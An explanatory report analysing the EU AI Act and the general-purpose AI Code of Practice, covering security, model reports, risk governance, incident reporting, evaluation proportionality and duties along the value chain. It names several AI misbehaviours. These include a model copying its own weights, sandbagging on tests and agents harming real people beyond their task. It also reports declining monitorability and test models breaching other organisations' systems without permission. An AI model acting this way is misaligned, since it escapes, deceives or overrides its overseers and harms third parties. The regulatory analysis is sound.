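A company must design its security measures to stop, at a minimum, theft of the model by insiders or by a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own parameters to another computer. The company must protect the model against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, but a leading laboratory would find it hard to claim that it doesn't. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt, because a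 thief would gain little from it.

Before releasing a model, the company explains its decision in a model report. The Code of Practice requires the report to give a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that argument would fail. The report also contains all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

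The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to approve it. It may accept the full version up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. So for the first weeks after release, the public may be using a model whose safety argument no official has checked.

A company can skip some steps, such as publishing a summary, for a model similar to an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other sign of greater risk. Any model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the chapter's risk process, so the evidence that it is safe may be little more than a lack of known problems.

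### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 covers who manages systemic risk within the company. It separates four responsibilities:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring belong to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
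- Assurance belongs to internal or external auditors, who tell the board whether the process works.

A company that follows this division, adapted to its risks, is presumed to meet this part of the commitment. It may choose another structure if it still allocates all four responsibilities clearly.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published on 28 October, focuses on this division because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. It interprets the text using proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist.

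The two principles can conflict in a small company. Proportionality is a reason to let a few people share the work, but dividing responsibilities does little in practice if the person who wants to release the model also judges its risks. As a compromise, the chapter allows a single board member to handle oversight but still requires at least one person in management to support and monitor the risk process.

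The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include employees saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and companies not retaliating against those who report systemic risks to the authorities.

The separation of roles is useful, but the chapter doesn't give the risk officer a veto. An executive team could record the officer's objection and release the model anyway, as long as it could argue that the risk was acceptable. The company would have to describe its decision process in the model report, where the AI Office would see it.

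### Deadlines for incident reports

The ninth commitment sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
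| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

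Suppose the CV tool systematically rejects disabled applicants because of a fault in the laboratory's larger model. The CV firm's duty to report this begins in December 2027, but the laboratory's duty already applies. But the laboratory may never hear about the problem, because it doesn't see the applications or the hiring decisions. To make such problems easier to discover, the chapter requires companies to tell customers and users how to report incidents. Companies must also check sources such as news reports and social media.

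The tenth commitment requires companies to keep the main documentation for at least ten years after release. They have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Outsiders will therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

### Who has signed and what it changes

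In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

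Signing the Code of Practice gives a company a way to show that it meets its duties under the Act, but doesn't change those duties. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. For companies that follow the Code, the Commission will focus on checking whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine because of those commitments. But by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could keep every commitment and still lose a case.

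Companies that have not signed the Code must show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta can therefore refuse the Code's commitments but will probably have to explain where its own measures differ from them. The same applies to xAI, but only for transparency and copyright.

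### Can companies set their own limits?

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is much less clear about how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which ones to accept. A company that wants to release a risky model has a reason to set its limits high, and two companies with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions about release without breaking their commitments.

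The chapter does require a company to set its limits before it makes the decision. The company must justify those limits, make them measurable and send them to the AI Office, so it can't wait for the test results and then declare them acceptable. The framework must also be state of the art, which gives the Office a reason to object if one company's limits are far looser than its rivals'.

That makes cheating harder, but a company can still change its framework later. It must record how and why, and the Office will see the change. However, the chapter doesn't expressly forbid a company from raising its limit shortly before its next model would exceed it. The rule that one tier must remain unreached doesn't prevent this either, because the company can add a new tier at the top.

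More fundamentally, the Communication of 2000 reserves this political choice for governments. Leaving it to companies is easier to defend for the CV tool than for biological weapons. A national authority can compare many similar CV tools, and the harm from one mistake is limited. With biological weapons, most of the people at risk are not the company's customers, and a single failure could be irreversible.

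The drafters had a practical reason not to write a limit into the Code. In 2025 there was no agreed scale for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and any limit might soon have been obsolete. That reason will weaken as the AI Office collects frameworks from competing companies and can compare their limits. The drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and such a review could make the strictest workable limits a common minimum.

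## How much model testing the law can demand

The laboratory can place its larger model in a risk tier only if it knows what the model can do, which it learns mainly by testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

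There is still no official standard for such tests. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, found none that covered the quality of the tests. For now, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute.

The Code describes in some detail what makes a good test but doesn't specify how many tests are enough. A cautious regulator can always think of another test, but the AI Office can't simply insist on it because proportionality limits what EU bodies may require.

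### What makes a good test

Measure 3.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use the same one. A recital accepts less advanced methods only where they conclusively rule out the risk.

The tests must examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and surroundings enable it to do. The Code's examples include question sets and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

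Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the full risk assessment before release. The quick tests that a company runs during development don't have to meet it. In the full assessment, each test needs three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The company needs enough test cases, for example, and must keep them out of the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
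- Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A small test can miss a rare success. Suppose the laboratory's model attempts a cyberattack 20 times and fails every time. If attempts are independent, a model with a 3% success rate would still fail all 20 times in 54% of such tests, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of test runs should therefore reflect how often a real attacker could try.

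The company must also bring out the model's full abilities in testing, a process the Code calls elicitation. Testers may need to give the model better instructions, more computing time, extra tools or further training. They must use at least as much skill as the attackers in the risk scenario, and give the model at least the tools it will probably have in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests (sandbagging).

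Finally, the company has to test its safeguards under attack, and the more its safety argument depends on them, the more thorough the testing has to be. If it argues that a tier 2 model is safe to release because filters block dangerous requests, it has to find out how easily people can get past those filters.

### Staff, time and outside evaluators

The people who run these tests need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which they can show with a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for testing most risks with most methods. Testers must also have enough computing power and engineering support to repeat runs and fix software faults that would make the model look weaker than it is.

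Under the Code, testers should, where appropriate, be able to see the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and to use the version with the fewest safeguards. Someone who tests only the public version may learn that it refuses to help with an attack without learning whether it could. Wider access also increases the risk of a leak, so the Code requires matching security measures. The company judges first what access is appropriate.

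Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They may not depend on the company financially or in their operations or management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. An evaluator that earned most of its income from the company would probably not qualify. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

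The Code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a safe reference model. The second is when the company started looking early and still found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must count the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the company itself decides how much weight to give that uncertainty.

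Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similar-safety exception applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could show that the company's report was wrong, but only after the model is in use.

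### When a demand for testing is proportionate

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) offers a way to decide which tests a regulator can justify requiring. The paper grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened. Both lead authors work at the Office, so the paper is a useful sign of how officials there may reason, though the authors write in a personal capacity. Several of the other authors work for organisations that evaluate models, and one of them helped create a test that the paper discusses.

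They apply the three parts of proportionality in turn. A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk, which they judge by four criteria:

- It is realistic, so it includes difficulties such as incomplete information.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't do this.
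- It is specific to the risk, for example because it measures an ability that an attacker would need.
- It is rigorous, which means that it measures validly and reliably.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Burden includes the staff, time and computing power the company needs to develop and run the test. It also includes intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or an interruption of service.

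A test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value. Higher or more uncertain risk justifies more testing. The regulator should also consider the company's size and whether the company caused the burden itself. For instance, a company that announces it will release a model two weeks after training ends has little reason to object that a 20-day test would delay the launch.

The paper illustrates this with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each point is one evaluation, and each testing method forms a curve because a company can learn more from the same method by taking on a greater burden, using more tasks or better tools. The suitability requirement excludes evaluations below a minimum level of effectiveness, and the necessity requirement excludes any that are no more effective than a less burdensome one. The remaining points form a frontier, and balancing means choosing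 one of them.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues try out the framework on a scenario in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit artificial flaws with the relevant code already in front of it | Failure suggests low ability, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low, because the test is self-contained and cheap to run |
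| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks in conditions close to those of human security experts | How far the model gets and where it fails | Higher, because testers must set up and connect several systems |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a large and varied set of flaws from start to finish | The most reliable measure of ability in this scenario | Apparently the highest, and it rises with the number of tasks |

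HonestCyberEval works as a screening test. It points a model to the right piece of code, and a model that can't exploit a flaw with that help is unlikely to find one on its own in a large program. But success doesn't show that the model can do the searching, which is much of the work in a real attack.

A made-up calculation shows how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose that 10% of the models under test could carry out the real attack. These capable models pass the screening test 99% of the time, while the others pass it 60% of the time because it is easy. The probability that a model is capable is then:

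After a failure: (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 0.3%

After a pass: (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

A failure therefore cuts the probability from 10% to 0.3%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%. The AI Office would have little reason to require CyberGym as well after a failure, but good reason after a pass, because passing the first test resolves very little of the uncertainty.

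The paper concludes that each of the three methods has a place on the frontier. This is plausible, but it rests on descriptions of how the tests work, not on measured costs or results. A small version of CyberGym might be cheaper and more informative than BountyBench. The three tests also leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption, so a model that failed all of them could still be dangerous.

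### When to stop

Under the paper's approach, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, since proportionality favours running cheaper tests first, and move to the more demanding tests if the first results were worrying or inconclusive. Testing would continue until the evaluators had enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives this confidence considerable weight against the cost of further tests, which keeps the company from stopping too soon.

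The approach fits the Code, which requires a broader or deeper assessment when quick tests give cause for concern. It also fits the Commission's 2000 Communication, under which a precautionary measure should lead to more research.

The paper doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. No test can determine the required level, because it depends on how severe the harm would be. Being 95% sure that a model can't help a burglar pick a lock may be plenty, but the same confidence about a biological weapon would leave a 5% chance of being wrong about something that could kill very large numbers of people.

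Mougan and colleagues leave three research problems open. Nobody has established how much information a test must provide to be suitable. There is no agreed way to tell when two tests are equally effective, since one may be more realistic and the other more precise. Researchers also need to find out how to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without learning less from them. Until they make progress, officials will often have to use their own judgement about whether a test is necessary, and EU courts would rarely overturn it.

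### Tests that models outgrow

The framework assumes that when a model passes an easy test, a harder one is available. This became doubtful in cybersecurity during 2026. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, has had this problem with its own tests. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December the two OpenAI models in the title had solved the hardest one in every completed run. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An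 earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

Success in such a realistic test is far stronger evidence of danger than success in HonestCyberEval. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. But when models go from never passing the test to always passing it, a company cannot use the scores to see that it is approaching its next risk tier, or to measure how much more capable the next model is. The test would then be a poor choice for the AI Office to demand, by the paper's own criterion of sensitivity.

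Saturated tests, on which the leading models all get top marks, also open a gap in the Code. If a new model and its safe reference model both score 100%, the new one meets the benchmark condition for skipping outside evaluators, even if it is much more capable. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and other signs of greater risk still count, so the AI Office has grounds to object, but it would first need to notice that the scores no longer showed differences in capability.

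The cost of developing harder tests counts as part of the burden on a company, so it is harder to justify requiring one company to develop a new test than to use an existing one. The Code's recitals encourage companies to share methods and infrastructure, and if five laboratories split the cost of developing a test equally, each pays a fifth.

More realistic tests can also endanger people outside the company. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing around the start of October. Mougan and colleagues count the burden on the provider and its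 users but don't mention harm to third parties, which a regulator that demands realism should also consider.

Hacking is among the easier risks to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Loss of control and mass manipulation have no such simple check. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) warns that common benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the Code covers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the EU, says safety benchmarks are still being developed and recommends using them alongside capability tests.

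*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that sorts 19 existing benchmarks under the Code's four named risks and applies them to 18 models. It also tests whether a model behaves differently when a task is reworded without changing its meaning. Readers can rate a model by its average result or its worst one, so the same evidence can produce a reassuring grade or an alarming one. The index uses 1,188 test items, about 63 per benchmark. At that size, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to separate two similar models. The index can help screen models with little effort and make results public, but its evidence is too weak to support a decision to release a dangerous model.

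### What a failed test can prove

Besides counting successes, evaluators read a model's written reasoning to see whether the model misunderstood a task or held back. The Code lists this reasoning as one way to show internal validity, provided it reflects how the model actually works and evaluators can follow it.

This evidence may be getting weaker. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's own tests of leading models before their release. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

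The finding is mainly about monitoring AI agents while they work, but it also matters for the tests that companies run for the Code, because evaluators rely on some of the same signs to tell whether a model is really trying. It doesn't show that any particular company's results are wrong.

In the screening example, suppose that capable models fail the easy test 20% of the time instead of 1%, because some of them hold back and the evaluators don't notice. The probability that a model that fails is capable then rises from 0.3% to about 5%, so the same score on the same test is much weaker evidence of safety.

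The law relies on test results, and companies mostly need those results to show what a model can't do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. If the laboratory's model completes a realistic attack, it clearly has the ability, and that would easily justify a protective measure under *Alpharma*. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to elicit it. The failure supports release only as far as the evaluators can rule out the second explanation.

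Proportionality could lead to fewer tests for a company whose models are hard to assess, because a test that provides less information is less suitable and the AI Office has weaker grounds to demand it. Precaution is the better guide in that case. It would let the Office expect a wider safety margin from a company that can no longer follow its model's reasoning.

It could also ask the laboratory to assume that the model can carry out an attack and show that the safeguards would stop it, instead of relying on evidence that the model can't. A misleading test would do less to undermine that argument, but monitoring is one of the main safeguards, and it depends on the properties that the institute found to be weakening. If neither argument holds, the laboratory has to restrict access to the model or withhold it. Either would usually cost far more than another month of testing, so the laboratory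 could hardly call a better test disproportionate.

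## How duties pass from a model to a system built on it

A laboratory can test its model for months and still know little about how well a particular CV tool built on it will rank applicants. The firm that makes the tool has to find that out, partly by relying on information from the laboratory. The table shows who owes which duties and when each duty begins.

| Company | Role | Main duties | From |
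|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of the model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus risk assessment if the model poses systemic risk | August 2025 |
| Laboratory | Supplier to a high-risk system | Written agreement with the CV firm | December 2027 |
| CV firm | Provider of the system | Risk management, data quality, testing, conformity assessment and monitoring | December 2027 |
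| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it | December 2027 |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides such a chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The CV firm is an integrator, and also a fine-tuner if it trains the laboratory's model further on old applications.

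### What the laboratory must disclose

Article 53 requires the laboratory to give the CV firm enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet its own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum. The list in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and how the model works with other software. It also includes the model's size, licence and input format, and the type and origin of its training data.

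Most of this helps an engineer connect the model to a product, but little of it helps the firm judge whether the model treats women fairly. The laboratory must also document how it looked for bias in its data and, for a model with systemic risk, the results of its evaluations. But under Annex XI it must provide those details to the AI Office, not to its customers.

The firm can ask for more information than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum. Under the Code of Practice's Transparency chapter, if the firm needs the information to comply with the Act, signatories promise to provide it within 14 days of the request, except in exceptional circumstances. They may still protect their trade secrets.

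### The written agreement with suppliers

From December 2027, *Article 25* will give the firm another basis for its requests. In the European Commission's consolidated version, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a component to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, so the rule covers laboratories that supply models as well as suppliers of tools and components.

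The Act leaves the details of the agreement to the two companies, although the AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. Suppliers of free and open-source tools need no agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if the model is open-source. This is awkward for a firm that downloads a free model, because its only dealing with the developer may have been accepting the licence.

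Even a paying customer may have no contract with the laboratory, because many firms rent access to models from a cloud company. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends passing information along existing contracts. The CV firm would ask the cloud company, which would ask the laboratory. This is practical because a firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. However, Article 25 mentions only duties towards the provider of the high-risk system, so the cloud company would need its own contract with the laboratory to be sure of an answer.

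Schnurr would also let suppliers refuse requests that don't relate to a specific legal duty, and would entitle the firm to ask more of suppliers whose components have more effect on the system's risks. The CV firm could demand a lot from the laboratory, whose model scores the applicants, and very little from the maker of its calendar software. Large suppliers would benefit from these limits, and CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series. But without any limit, a supplier with thousands of customers could spend much of its time answering speculative questions.

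### When another company becomes the provider

The supermarket chain starts out as a deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The chain would do this if it sold the CV tool to its franchisees as its own product, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
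- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The chain might retrain the tool on its own hiring decisions in a way that the firm's assessment didn't foresee and that makes the ranking less fair.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The chain might buy a general office assistant and set it up to rank applicants.

The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system but must help the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

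### Whether a laboratory can avoid the role by forbidding high-risk uses

A laboratory that sells only a model doesn't need a ban to avoid becoming the provider of the CV tool, because the CV firm builds the tool and supplies it under its own name. A ban matters more if the laboratory also sells a finished general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, that the supermarket chain can use directly for hiring.

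Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such an all-purpose assistant is high-risk unless the laboratory consistently excludes high-risk uses. Leon Smith (2026) makes this point in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. If the laboratory doesn't exclude those uses, it would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The supermarket chain would remain a deployer, since the rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that weren't already high-risk.

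The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides what a general-purpose system is for, and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. This describes how people use such systems, but it fits the Act poorly, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes and advertises.

A ban therefore works only if it is clear and concrete and the laboratory repeats it consistently in its contracts, instructions and advertising. If the chain ignores such a ban and ranks applicants with the assistant, the chain becomes the provider. The laboratory then doesn't have to give it documents or help, because Article 25 exempts an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use. This is fair to a laboratory that can't prevent every misuse, but it leaves the duties with the company that knows least about the system.

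Article 25 does not similarly exempt model suppliers from the written agreement. Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed their product for such uses or had knowingly accepted one. The legislators rewrote this paragraph of Article 25 in 2026 without adding an exemption, which makes it harder to read one into the text. Either way, banning high-risk uses doesn't affect a model supplier's duties under Articles 53 and 55.

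### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The CV firm may fine-tune the laboratory's model, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own task. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the further training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

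The laboratory's larger model took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the line is:

3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> / 3 = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Suppose the firm fine-tunes this model, which has 400 billion parameters, on a million old applications of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times:

6 × (400 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>

This is about 1/1,700 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the laboratory used.

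If the firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a third of the systemic-risk threshold for such a model, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A laboratory that doesn't disclose its compute can therefore make the test stricter for its customers, though few of them come near either figure. A company that exceeded the applicable figure would have to document only its own changes under Article 53, such as the new training data. But its modified model would also pose systemic risk, so the heavier duties of Article 55 would apply too.

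Compute measures the amount of training but not its effect on the model. A short round of fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals or teach it to prefer male applicants without making the firm a model provider. The high-risk rules partly fill this gap. The CV firm must test its finished tool however little it changed the model, and the supermarket chain's changes to that tool can count as a substantial modification even if they use very little compute.

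### Why a safe model can be part of an unfair tool

Even if the laboratory's model passes every test for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, the results provide no evidence that the CV tool is accurate or fair, because none of those tests involves ranking job applicants. A bias test on the model would be more relevant but still not enough, because the tool also includes the firm's instructions to the model, software that extracts text from CVs, and a pass mark.

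For example, suppose the model gives a passing score to 64% of qualified applicants, blind or sighted, when it receives their complete CVs. The text extractor comes from another supplier. It loses part of the text in 2% of sighted applicants' CVs, but in 20% of blind applicants' CVs because of the assistive software they use. If the tool never shortlists anyone whose CV is incomplete, the shares of qualified applicants on the shortlist are:

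Sighted applicants: 0.98 × 64% ≈ 63%

Blind applicants: 0.80 × 64% ≈ 51%

The model treats both groups equally, but the tool doesn't. Conversely, a model that marks down foreign names may do less harm in a tool that removes names first.

The firm can find such gaps without the laboratory's help, because it has the applications and can see the scores. But it still needs some evidence about the model itself.

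| Evidence about the model | Why the firm needs it | Why it may be unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Results of bias and accuracy tests | To decide which weaknesses to look for in the tool | The laboratory may regard performance data as commercially sensitive |
| Whether the firm's test CVs were in the training data | A model that has already seen the test cases may do misleadingly well | Annex XII covers the type and origin of the data, not each document |
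| Known ways to manipulate the model | To protect the tool against hidden text in CVs | Details could help attackers |
| Notice of changes to the model | To know when to repeat its tests | The firm may have a contract only with a cloud company |

Schnurr suggests choosing the method of disclosure according to how sensitive the information is. The laboratory could publish general facts and share test results under a confidentiality agreement. It could show the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it on the firm's behalf. Companies could arrange a third-party check by contract, but Article 25 doesn't currently provide for giving the information to an authority instead of the firm.

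If an authority investigating the CV tool can't finish because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority may therefore learn something about the model that the firm tried and failed to find out before launch.

A firm must show that its tool meets the Act's requirements even if the model's supplier gives it no information. The firm can test more widely, narrow the tool's purpose or switch to another model. If it still can't show that the tool meets the requirements, it isn't allowed to sell the tool.

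### Agents whose uses nobody fixed in advance

Unlike the CV tool, which does one job, an AI agent plans its own steps and carries them out with other software, such as e-mail and calendars. Nannini and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the draft standards treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent is an AI system, and the general-purpose model inside it is covered by separate rules. The legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. One clearly high-risk example in the paper is a recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs, questions candidates by chat, schedules interviews and drafts rejection e-mails.

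A general office agent is harder to classify. Its provider may have ruled out its use for hiring, but a store manager could ask it to find someone for the fish counter, and it might collect and rank applications without being told to. Schnurr thinks that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably change its intended purpose and make the deployer the provider. The manager's request might then make the supermarket chain responsible for a conformity assessment that nobody had carried out, though it is unclear whether one request is enough. In June 2026, the AI Office was preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

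Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is feasible for a hiring agent with a fixed set of tools, but much less feasible for a general agent that chooses its tools as it works. Such an agent might consult a search engine whose operator has signed no agreement and doesn't know that the service is contributing to a hiring decision. Schnurr notes that web services like this are often free to use but rarely open-source, so the exemption for open-source suppliers doesn't cover them.

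Tests of individual components also reveal less about an agent than about a simple tool. If a hiring agent takes five steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it handles only about 90% of applications without an error (0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.904). Agents working together may also behave in ways that none of them showed alone.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable "behavioral drift" can't currently meet the Act's requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example because it stores memories of earlier tasks. A large enough change is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment, but a provider that can't trace the changes can't tell when a new assessment is required.

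This conclusion comes from legal analysis and working drafts of the standards, not from experiments with agents, but it is still convincing because a test before sale proves little about a system that has changed since. It doesn't rule out every hiring agent, because a provider can keep the same version of the model, limit the available tools and log what the agent stores in memory. The paper also recommends enforcing access limits outside the language model, so that someone who manipulates the model can't use it to open other files.

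### When the AI Office supervises the system

If the laboratory builds a hiring tool on its own model, it already has the evidence that the CV firm struggles to get. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated version, also puts the model and the tool under the same supervisor, the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising systems that companies build on their own models, with some exceptions but none for hiring.

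The European Parliament and Council justify this in the amendment's preamble as a way to make supervision more coherent, since the Commission already supervises the models. The rule covers whole corporate groups, so a company can't avoid the AI Office by putting its model and its hiring tool in separate subsidiaries.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the laboratory will report serious incidents involving its tool to the AI Office, which will pass the information to a national authority. Before the Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the national authority for each market affected.

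When the AI Office examines the laboratory's tool, it already has access to information about the model. The national authority supervising the CV firm's rival tool may have to ask the Office for the same information. If the firm fine-tuned the model so heavily that the firm became a model provider, the AI Office would probably supervise its tool too, because the firm would then be the provider of both the model and the tool.

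The AI Office has a complaint form for the systems it supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55 or matters under Article 89(2), which gives companies that build on a model a separate right to complain. The CV firm would have to use that right if the laboratory withheld the Annex XII information. A complaint could take longer than the firm can delay its launch, so the firm would do better to secure the evidence by contract before it chooses a model.

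## Internal testing and the Commission's enforcement powers

The CV firm's complaint to the AI Office concerns a model that the laboratory has already released, but the laboratory's own staff may have been using it for months before any customer could. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. The Commission has questioned both companies, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer hasn't released.

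### Models in use before release

Pistillo's legal commentary, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, deals with internal deployment, meaning a company's internal use of its own model or system. For example, the legal department might use a model to draft contracts, or engineers might let it write code for the next model. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

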